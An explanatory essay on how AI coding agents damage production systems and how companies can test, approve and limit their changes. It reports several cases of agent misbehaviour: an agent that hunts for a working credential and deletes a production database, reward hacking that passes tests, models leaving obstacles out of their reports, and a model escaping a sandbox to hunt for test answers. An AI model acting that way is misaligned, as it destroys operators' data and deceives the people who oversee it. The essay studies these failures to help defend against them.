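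Railway does offer narrower tokens, but they limit only where a token works, and Crane also wanted to limit what it can do. A token that manages a production website's domain names has to work in production, so limiting it to that environment might still have let the agent delete the production database.

The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest one Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

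When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation may be no more reliable than the one Lemkin received, but it fits a finding from Amazon. According to *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amazon's Gaurav Gupta and Vatshank Chaturvedi found that agents form false assumptions about their environment when they reason for too long without checking it. Their colleague Anoop Deoras recommends sandboxes, where an agent can test its assumptions without harming production. At PocketOS, the agent's false assumption seems to have been about where the sandbox ended.

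Newer models still make such mistakes. In July 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

### Building a boundary

When a program sends a command with a token, the service checks whether the token is valid and permits that command. It does not check whether the sender is a person or an agent, or whether the work was supposed to stay in staging. A written rule such as "never run destructive commands" may make an agent less likely to send one, but the service will still run any that the token permits. PocketOS had given its agent rules of this kind. Techzine also concludes that rules in a prompt are not enforceable controls.

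The shop can start by using separate accounts with its cloud provider for staging and production. Each account has its own users and permissions, and a token from the staging account has no access to production unless someone grants it. An agent with full control of the staging account could destroy everything there, but the shop would only have to rebuild staging.

Separate accounts don't help if the agent can find a production token, and a developer's computer often holds several. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all the variables on the machine instead, and exposed live passwords. The shop should run its agent on a machine or in a container without production credentials, because telling the agent to ignore them is not enough.

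Some tasks need a production credential. It should cover one environment, allow as few operations as possible, and expire soon. A Terraform plan, for example, needs only permission to read settings. Permission to read customers' records requires more caution, because an agent with read-only access can still copy them somewhere unsafe.

The shop can also delay deletion. The service then hides the data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period, during which anyone with the right permission can restore it. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway waited 48 hours to destroy a volume deleted through its website, but applied no such delay to one deleted through its API, the interface for commands from other software. A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for both. Replit waits seven days before it permanently deletes a production database.

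A delay before a deletion becomes permanent helps only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes the shop's archive of old invoices at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday, but the accounting program that needs the archive does not run until Monday. Delaying the deletion of whole volumes also does not protect a database from changes to its contents, such as an agent setting every price to zero.

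Another option is to require confirmation. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would stop a person who clicked the wrong button, but an agent that can look up the name can also type it. Approval has to come through something the agent can't use, such as an engineer's phone.

In case all of this fails, the shop needs backups in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot reach. A backup in the same volume as the data helps after a faulty edit but is lost if the volume is deleted. Even with a separate backup, the shop would lose any orders placed since the last backup.

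The table shows what each safeguard would probably have done in the three incidents.

| Safeguard | Replit | Amazon | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate database or account for test work | Prevented the deletion | No help if the engineers meant to change the live system | Prevented it, unless the agent found a production token |
| Credential limited to the task | Prevented the deletion | Prevented the outage, if Amazon's explanation is right | Prevented the deletion |
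| Approval from a person, outside the agent's control | Prevented the deletion | Prevented the outage, if the person understood the plan | Prevented the deletion |
| Delayed deletion | Helped only if it covered deletions inside the database | Possibly shortened the outage | Let PocketOS restore the data within minutes |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Backups survived, and Lemkin recovered the data | Unclear, as no report mentions lost data | Limited the loss to data newer than the last backup |

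The shop can test its boundary before relying on it. An engineer can put a worthless volume in the production account, then try to delete it from inside the sandbox with every credential they can find there. If any attempt succeeds, the agent could have deleted the order database the same way. The engineer should repeat the test whenever someone adds a credential or connects another service, because the boundary can drift like any other setting.

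### Could any tool or person have done the same?

Amazon argues that its outage could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action", and said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. When it reviewed a series of outages in March 2026, it said only one had involved AI and again blamed user error for it, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon sells Kiro and so has an interest in this explanation, but other outages that involved no AI agent support it. Facebook's engineers disconnected their whole backbone with one command, and Honeycomb's engineers destroyed servers while following written instructions.

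Abdelwahab replies that agents use the same permissions differently. They work faster, and their actions are less closely tied to what someone asked for. A person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. Railway has an interest too, since this explanation shifts some blame away from its API. Still, the PocketOS agent did carry on when a credential failed, by searching for one that worked.

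Suppose the shop's engineers block nine of the ten routes from its sandbox to production. A person who makes a random slip will probably hit a blocked route, but an agent that keeps trying routes until one works will find the open one.

An overly broad permission is a kind of latent defect. PocketOS's token did no harm while people used it only for domain names, but the agent's search triggered the defect. Even if agents are no more careless than people, more work means more chances to trigger such a defect. Suppose a person or agent misuses an overly broad permission in one task out of 100,000. A team that completes 1,250 tasks a year has about a 1.2% chance of at least one such accident a year. If agents raise the number of tasks to 125,000, the chance is about 71%.

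Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The company sells protection against such accidents. The count alone can't show how agents compare with people, because that would also require knowing how many tasks each had completed and with what permissions.

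## Is a passing test weaker evidence when an AI wrote the change?

Even if the online shop keeps its agent away from production, it has to decide how much to trust the tests that the agent's changes pass. Suppose the shop tests 100 changes, and ten are faulty. If the tests catch eight of the ten, 92 changes pass, and two of those (2.2%) are faulty.

AI could make that figure worse in two ways. AI-written changes might contain more faults. If 20 of 100 changes were faulty and the tests still caught 80% of them, four of the 84 passing changes (4.8%) would be faulty. Or the faults might be harder to catch. If ten of 100 changes were faulty and the tests caught only five, five of the 95 passing changes (5.3%) would be faulty.

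The approver faces about the same risk in both cases, but the tests have become less informative only in the second. Production failure figures seldom separate the two cases.

### Revising until the tests pass

An agent that revises its work until the tests pass may satisfy the tests without doing what the shop wanted. Suppose a test submits a gift note of 250 characters and checks that the packing-slip program doesn't crash. The agent can pass it by cutting every note to 200 characters, but customers who write longer notes then lose the end of their messages. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists incomplete programs and faked tests among the known forms of reward hacking.

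Human developers also revise until the tests pass, but they make fewer attempts. Suppose 2% of wrong versions would pass the shop's tests. A developer who writes three wrong versions has about a 6% chance that one of them passes, while an agent that writes thirty has a 45% chance. The agent's figure could be higher, because it reads the error messages and revises the code to satisfy whatever the tests check. It could also be lower, because a capable agent may write a correct version on its second attempt.

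### The same mistake in the code and the tests

Suppose the shop asks for gift notes and wants one for each recipient, because some customers send parcels to several people. The agent misreads the request and allows one note per order. If it also writes the tests, they check for one note per order and pass.

If each person reading a request has a 5% chance of misreading it in a particular way, two people who independently write the code and the tests will both misread it that way only 0.25% of the time. When only one of them does, a test fails and exposes the disagreement. If one agent writes both, the mistake could get through 5% of the time. Using a second agent for the tests may not bring this back down to 0.25%, because two copies of the same model may misread a sentence in the same way.

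Developers often write their own tests too, so this weakness is not new. CrowdStrike's validation program likewise shared the mistake it should have caught.

### Obstacles that an agent leaves out

Suppose the packing-slip program won't start in the sandbox. The agent replaces it with a mock and reports that all tests passed, so the approver doesn't know that nobody has tried to print a gift note.

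In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often omitted any mention of obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the risk depends on the product as well as the model. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when it was being evaluated.

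### What does not depend on the author

Staging differs from production in the same ways whoever writes the change. If an agent had written OpenAI's telemetry service in 2024, the service would still have passed on a small staging cluster and overloaded the large production clusters. The pass was already almost worthless as evidence that the service was free of that kind of fault, so AI authorship could hardly have weakened it.

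AI can also test more thoroughly than most people have time to. A busy developer might try three gift notes, while an agent can try 300 within minutes, including emoji, Arabic text and an empty note. It could easily have written the 21 test cases that CrowdStrike lacked. But if all 300 tests are based on the same misunderstanding, or run in the same unrealistic sandbox, they will all miss the same fault.

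Amazon's cloud business combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to examine what a program can do instead of trying cases one at a time. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presents this as a way to find one-in-a-million bugs that the most advanced models miss. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS Project C2 Claims 800 Bugs Found in 22 Open Source Projects*, Project C2 has found more than 800 bugs, but the figure is Amazon's own and few customers have access so far. The method looks useful for faults that depend on the exact order of events, like many of those Yuan and colleagues studied.

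Companies seem to be testing more. The testing company CircleCI analysed more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026 (*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter Confident Commit, 2026). Teams were running more checks per workflow, and success rates on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low. This is encouraging, but a higher pass rate could come from better code or from easier tests.

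### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A program's maintainers may reject a change that passes its tests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 GitHub pull requests by five coding agents, of which maintainers merged 71%. The researchers read a sample of 600 rejected requests and recorded a main reason for each. Failed tests or builds accounted for 17%, and duplicates of other work for 23%. Another 38% closed without meaningful attention from a person.

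Reviewers called only about 6% incorrect or incomplete, but they couldn't have found faults in the changes they never read. The study therefore shows that tests alone explain few rejections, but not how often a passing change was wrong.

Benchmarks have also exposed problems with using tests to judge AI's work. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from open-source projects and grades its solutions by running tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model can pass such a test only by matching details its author happened to expect.

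FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November 2026. Even strong models therefore often write changes that maintainers wouldn't want. But the score does not show how many of the unwanted changes passed their tests, or how human developers would have scored.

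### One company over 28 months

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The engineers reached the target after ten months, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

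To look for harm, the researchers counted reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. They estimate that by April 2026, AI use had raised reverts per developer by about 40% and all pull requests per developer by about 80%. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, so a typical change was no more likely to need undoing.

They also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon afterwards. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so developers who used AI seem to have just been busier.

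He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out a slower one. Counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects and incidents, and the growing number of changes lowers the share of reverts. Developers may have used AI mainly for safer changes. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI, with many new programs and no limit on spending for AI tools.

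### Fewer people read the code

Even if every test passed, a human reviewer might notice that the shop wanted one note per recipient. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a person's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

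The share of changes that were reverted did not rise as human review declined. AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, people may rarely have caught the faults that lead to reverts, or the harm may take longer to appear. An approver at this company still has less human judgement to consider alongside the test results than before.

Bodkin and colleagues found that people in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output rose. Comment counts are a rough measure of review, since routine code needs fewer comments. Faros, which sells software for managing AI coding, reports that merges reviewed by neither a person nor an AI rose 31.3% among its customers as they moved from low to high AI use.

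### Evidence from many companies

Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) reports that greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable software delivery. Harvey and DeBellis argue that making more changes causes instability in companies without strong automated testing and quick feedback.

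RedMonk quotes the report's estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report both higher code quality and more instability. Writing more code, even if it is better, could explain only part of this, because DORA (2026) bases instability partly on how often changes succeed, and making more changes would not by itself lower that rate. People who use AI more might also work on projects that are riskier in ways the survey did not measure, and respondents may misjudge how often their changes fail.

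Faros compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use, using data on 22,000 developers, and found 242.7% more incidents per merged pull request in the periods of highest use. This is only a correlation, and Faros sells a remedy for the problem it describes. The company also concedes that an incident may not come from the latest change, and that one change can be linked to several incidents.

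Faros's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and that incidents per pull request more than tripled. If both were true across the same companies, the number of merged pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that developers were merging 16.2% more. The percentages may be averages over different groups of customers, and they are not a reliable basis for estimating the risk of a single change.

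Faros and DORA also disagree about whether good engineering protects a company when it adopts AI. DORA found that strong teams benefited from AI while weak ones had more trouble, but Faros saw the same deterioration in both. Faros has the advantage of using records rather than people's impressions, but its unclear ratios make its claim hard to assess.

### Amazon's review of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times. During one, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. The company's retail technology staff met on 10 March 2026 to discuss the problems. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts the newspaper's report that a document for the meeting first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but that someone removed those words before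 the meeting.

Amazon replied that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code. In the only one that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the document covered a longer period and "AI-assisted" includes changes that a person writes on an AI's advice, which a count of AI-written code would leave out.

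The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having such a requirement. NDTV later described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes. Those requirements could apply whether or not the engineers had used AI, so they don't contradict Amazon's denial.

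None of these accounts mentions whether the changes had passed tests, so the episode is poor evidence about the value of a passing test. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November, Amazon had revised its engineering guidelines to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

### Three times as many changes

Even if a passing test is equally good evidence for AI-written and human-written changes, a company that releases more changes will have more outages. If 0.1% of changes that pass their tests cause an outage, a company that releases 10,000 of them a year will have about 10 outages.

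| Changes a year | Share that cause an outage | Outages a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.1% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.12% | 36 |
| 30,000 | 0.033% | 10 |

If the shop makes three times as many changes at the same failure rate, it has three times as many outages. The third row also raises the failure rate by one-fifth. DORA uses the same proportion in a sample calculation of what AI costs and saves, where the rise from 5% to 6% is assumed rather than measured (InfoQ, 2026). Of the 26 extra outages in that row, 20 come from the increase in changes alone.

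To stay at ten outages a year, the shop would have to cut its failure rate by two-thirds. Suppose 1% of its changes are faulty when they reach the tests, and every faulty change that passes causes an outage. Of 30,000 changes a year, 300 would be faulty, and the tests would have to catch 290 of them, or about 97%, up from 90% now.

He and his colleagues found that the median pull request at the company they studied grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not merely split each change into three smaller ones, each with a third of the risk. If they had, the calculation would exaggerate the danger.

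More changes also make each outage harder to diagnose. At 10,000 changes a year, an engineer who suspects a change released in the past day has about 27 to check, and at 30,000 there are about 82. Spotify, whose monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, has adapted its rollback capacity as well as its testing and monitoring, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

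## What should be checked before approving an AI-generated change?

With 30,000 changes a year, the online shop has to approve about 120 every working day. At 20 minutes each, that is 40 hours of reviewing a day, or full-time work for five people. Companies and researchers have proposed several ways to save some of that time or give reviewers better evidence.

### Approval by an experienced engineer

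In March 2026 Amazon reportedly planned to have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes, though it denied having such a requirement. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, quotes an internal note that listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the causes of recent incidents. A company that has not yet written rules for such cases can at least rely on a senior engineer's judgement.

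An experienced engineer may also know things that are not in any file. One at Reddit remembered the route reflectors, though only after the outage. Experience helps less when a change looks harmless in the code and does damage only when it runs on thousands of machines.

Senior engineers' time is scarce too. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Anthropic's Claude Code team looks for the least human review time that does not raise reverts or incidents. This is a sensible target for faults that appear soon after release. If faults take months to appear, the team may cut review too much and not see the effect on reverts or incidents until long afterwards.

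### Rehearsal in a digital twin

Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, proposes using a digital twin to check AI agents' planned actions in data centres and networks. A digital twin is a model of a particular system that software keeps up to date with measurements from the real one. The twin simulates each action, which can go ahead only if it passes and receives a "validation certificate". If no action satisfies all the constraints, a human operator decides which constraint to relax. Cruzes wants this check because mistakes spread quickly in such systems. For example, moving computing work to another room can overload the cooling there.

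Engineers at Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom have built a similar system for network changes. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI agents that work out what a change might affect, write tests for it and run them in a twin. A person gives the final approval. The engineers tested the system on eight invented scenarios, each with a good and a broken version of the change, and it blocked 94% of the broken ones. It did worst on a faulty backup route, which it caught 60% of the time.

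They also replayed two real incidents from an internet provider on a laboratory copy with 25 routers. The system blocked the faulty change every time, in about seven minutes. In one incident, half the traffic disappeared at a router that lacked the necessary routes, so an ordinary connection test would have passed half the time. The agents were given the purpose of the change and checked for the specific routes.

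False alarms are a bigger problem. In the invented scenarios, only 64% of the changes the system blocked were broken. Since half of the test changes were good, it must have blocked more than half of the good ones. If 50 of a company's 1,000 changes were broken, a system with these error rates would block 47 of the broken changes and about 500 good ones, and engineers would soon start overriding it. The agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models would probably do better. But Auge and colleagues traced some of the false alarms to data missing from the twin, which a better model cannot supply.

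A twin can also stop matching production. Cruzes warns that if engineers replace equipment without updating the twin, it will approve actions for infrastructure that no longer exists, while the operator continues to trust it. The proposed remedy is to compare the twin's predictions with what happens in production and correct the twin when they differ. This works only for conditions that have already occurred in production, so Facebook could not have used it to correct a twin's predictions about losing its whole backbone, which had never happened before.

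Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, point out that a digital twin predicts what an action will do but does not determine whether it should go ahead under current conditions. For example, one program may propose sending more traffic to a group of servers while another proposes turning some of them off to save energy. Each action may be reasonable alone, but together they can cause an overload. They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and monitoring whether they still hold. Nobody has yet tested this outline.

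### Approval by a separate AI

Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub's Copilot can now approve pull requests as well as review them, so the shop could have one AI write a change and another approve it.

The researcher Eric Drexler has made a broader case for dividing up such work. In his open agency model, some AI systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a fixed budget and schedule. Independent monitoring then guides any revision. The alternative is a single system that plans, decides and acts, for reasons that others may not be able to see. Drexler doesn't specify which systems fill each role, so one capable system could in principle fill several.

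An agent whose training rewards finished tasks may benefit from a weak test. Using a separate checker with no stake in finishing the task removes this conflict of interest, but it does not correct errors in the test environment they both use.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The new version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. But the test values followed a predictable pattern, and the program had stopped storing them and instead generated them again when asked. It would have lost any real customer's data. Running the same tests again would not have revealed the problem, but a second AI might have noticed it by reading the code.

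Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two gaps that such tests leave open, one between what people want and the requirements they wrote down, and one between the test environment and the real world. Extra reviewers who rely on the same requirements and environment will examine the program more thoroughly, but they will still be working from the same mistaken assumptions.

Suppose 1,000 changes include ten with faults that are visible in the code and ten with faults that appear only at production size. If an AI checker catches 80% of the visible faults and none of the others, 12 faults get through. Three independent checkers would reduce that to about ten, and thirty would hardly improve on that. A team would gain more by giving one checker different evidence, such as the number of servers in production.

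### Small steps that an agent can undo

If nobody can be sure that an action is safe, the agent can at least take actions it can reverse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of AI agents that repairs failures in cloud systems this way. The group records the starting state before a repair. It then runs at most 20 commands and calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score is worse than before, a separate agent undoes the commands in reverse order.

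Every command must therefore be reversible. STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot undo or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Only one agent may make changes at a time.

STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud when it could undo failed attempts and try again. It solved three when it could try again without undoing them, and two when it had only one attempt at each problem. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but undoing failed attempts clearly helped.

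Another set of 18 problems shows the limits of such tests. In eight of them, STRATUS succeeded by restarting programs one after another, because the planted faults disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real fault, such as a wrong setting, might come back after the restart. They also concede that perfect undo is still not possible, partly because some actions affect outside systems.

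The severity score can also miss harm that appears late, as OpenAI's rollout checks did in 2024 while cached addresses hid the damage.

Other AI agents already help run production systems, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 review, notes that every report of an agent's success comes from the operator that built it.

### A procedure for the approver

An approver can combine these proposals in four steps:

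1. Write down what the change will do in production, precisely enough that someone could prove it wrong.
2. List the production conditions that this claim depends on, including size and traffic, settings and versions, data, dates, and the state of the system after a crash.
3. Mark the conditions that the preview reproduced. If nobody knows whether it reproduced one, leave that condition unmarked.
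4. For each unmarked condition, require a measurement, a limit on how much of production the change can reach, or a way back that someone has rehearsed.

The third step follows Singh and colleagues, who count unclear evidence as absent when deciding whether a claim has enough support. One of their examples is an AI agent that completes many tasks on copies of websites. If nobody has tested whether its permissions would restrain it on real accounts, the claim that it is safe to use there has no support, and completing more tasks on the copies would not add any.

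Reviewers should also check the sandbox's isolation. According to Krentsel and colleagues, in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

The agent that wrote the change can draft the list of checks, but someone with different information should add to it. If a production condition is known and easy to reproduce, it is usually best to measure how the change behaves under it. Limiting the rollout works when harm appears quickly, and being able to roll the change back is most useful when nobody knows what might go wrong.

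### Example: a monitoring program on every server

Suppose the shop has 500 servers in production and 50 in staging. An AI agent writes a small monitoring program that records each server's memory use and network connections every ten seconds and sends them to a central collector. Each time, the program also requests a list of all the servers from the control plane to label the data. The agent reports that the program ran on all 50 staging servers for 20 minutes, used less than 1% of their processor capacity and passed every test.

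The approver writes down the claim that the program can run on all 500 servers for a year without slowing the shop, and that engineers can remove it at any time.

| Production condition | Reproduced in the preview? | What the approver requires |
|---|---|---|
| The program uses little of a server's processor | Yes | Nothing more |
| 500 servers request the list | No, only 50 did | Measure the control plane's load with 25 and 50 servers |
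| The program runs for months | No, only 20 minutes | Measure how fast its files grow, and cap their size |
| Some servers are older or have different software | No, staging's are identical | Start with one server of each kind |
| The program's certificate expires | No | Read the expiry date and put someone in charge of renewal |
| The control plane is overloaded when engineers need to remove the program | No | Rehearse a removal that does not need the control plane |

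The first measurement is enough to send the change back. With 25 servers, the control plane looks up 3,750 records a minute (25 servers × 6 requests × 25 records), and with 50 it looks up 15,000. Doubling the servers quadruples the load, so 500 servers would need 1.5 million lookups a minute. If the control plane can handle at most a million, the program would overload it. The agent rewrites the program so that the collector requests the list once a minute for all the servers, which takes 500 lookups.

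The second measurement shows that the program writes 2 megabytes of logs a minute. That was only 40 megabytes during the preview, but it comes to 2.9 gigabytes a day. A server with 40 gigabytes free would fill up in two weeks, probably after the rollout had finished.

Engineers need a new way to remove the program, because the shop's usual deployment tool depends on the control plane. The approver asks for a ten-minute permit that the collector keeps renewing. When the permit runs out, the server's operating system stops the program. Engineers can then stop every copy by turning off renewal, even if the control plane is down. Singh and colleagues similarly warn that a robot's stop command offers no independent protection if it waits in the same blocked queue as other commands. With the permit, a failure of the collector will also stop all the monitoring, but the shop can keep selling without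 it.

The approver then accepts the revised program on these conditions:

- New measurements with 25 and 50 servers confirm that the load no longer quadruples.
- The program deletes its oldest logs once they reach one gigabyte.
- Engineers have stopped every copy in staging with the control plane turned off.
- The rollout starts with one server of each kind for a day, then goes to 50 servers, 250 and all 500. It pauses if the control plane's load or any server's disk use rises faster than the measurements predicted.
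- The approval lapses if the shop grows beyond 1,000 servers or somebody changes how often the program reports.

The last condition applies Belter and Głąbowski's idea of monitoring assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that the agent writing a program should also write monitors for the program's assumptions. People should review these monitors, because the agent won't have written any for assumptions it overlooked.

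### Dependencies that nobody lists

However, the approver can list only known conditions, and nobody at Reddit would have listed the route reflectors. Krentsel and colleagues argue that this problem has no general solution, because a more detailed test environment still leaves the question of what it omits. They make an exception for closed problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where a tester can try all 65,536 pairs.

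Limiting how many servers a change reaches at first, and having a way to undo it, help even when the list is missing a condition. If the monitoring program crashes the first server for a reason nobody imagined, the other 499 are still safe, and engineers can stop the program without first understanding the fault. The shop should therefore require both safeguards for any change that will reach every server, even if the preview reproduced every condition on the list.

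This reply fails when the harm begins after the rollout has ended, as it did with the fix that froze Microsoft's gateway servers. By then the change has reached every server, and engineers cannot roll it back until they work out which earlier change caused the problem. Permanent barriers between groups of servers can limit the damage, but Microsoft's failed. No check during approval reliably catches such a fault.

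### Approval by habit

Reviewers with 120 changes a day will not carefully fill in a table for each one. They will learn which answers get a change approved, and false alarms like Aether's will lead them to ignore warnings.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend giving more human attention to changes that could do more harm or would be harder to reverse. The shop could use the full procedure only for changes that reach many servers at once, delete data or alter permissions, and let software approve the rest. If 2% of changes qualify, reviewers have two or three a day, which take less than an hour. Software should sort the changes by facts it can check, such as the number of servers affected, and not by the author's description, because a risky change can sound harmless, as turning off an unused testing tool at Cloudflare probably did.

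The team can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally submitting a change with a known fault and having software block its release. If reviewers approve four out of ten of these changes, their approval is weak evidence that a change is safe to release.

Sorting introduces errors of its own. If software wrongly treats one in 1,000 of the remaining 29,400 changes as routine, about 29 risky changes a year will get no human review. The shop can tolerate this only if routine changes also go out gradually and have a tested rollback.

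### Changes that nobody can undo

An agent's task may edit files, add records to a database, change settings and call an outside service. Each of these systems keeps old versions in its own way, or not at all. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), researchers have studied coordinated undo for databases and for cloud applications, but not for a single task that changes such a mix of systems. The paper proposes labelling everything a task writes with the same identifier. Software could then find all of it, restore the old version where one exists, and otherwise take a compensating action.

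If the shop's agent charges 300 customers twice, for example, the compensating action is 300 refunds, but some customers may already have paid overdraft fees. The undo must also leave alone any orders that other programs have since changed.

Some harm cannot be undone, such as emailing customers' addresses to strangers. STRATUS would refuse an action that it could not undo, but a shop has to send emails. The shop can hold each mailing for an hour, have a person review it, and send it to 20 customers first. An error the reviewer misses would still reach those 20, so the approver has to decide beforehand whether the shop could accept that much harm.
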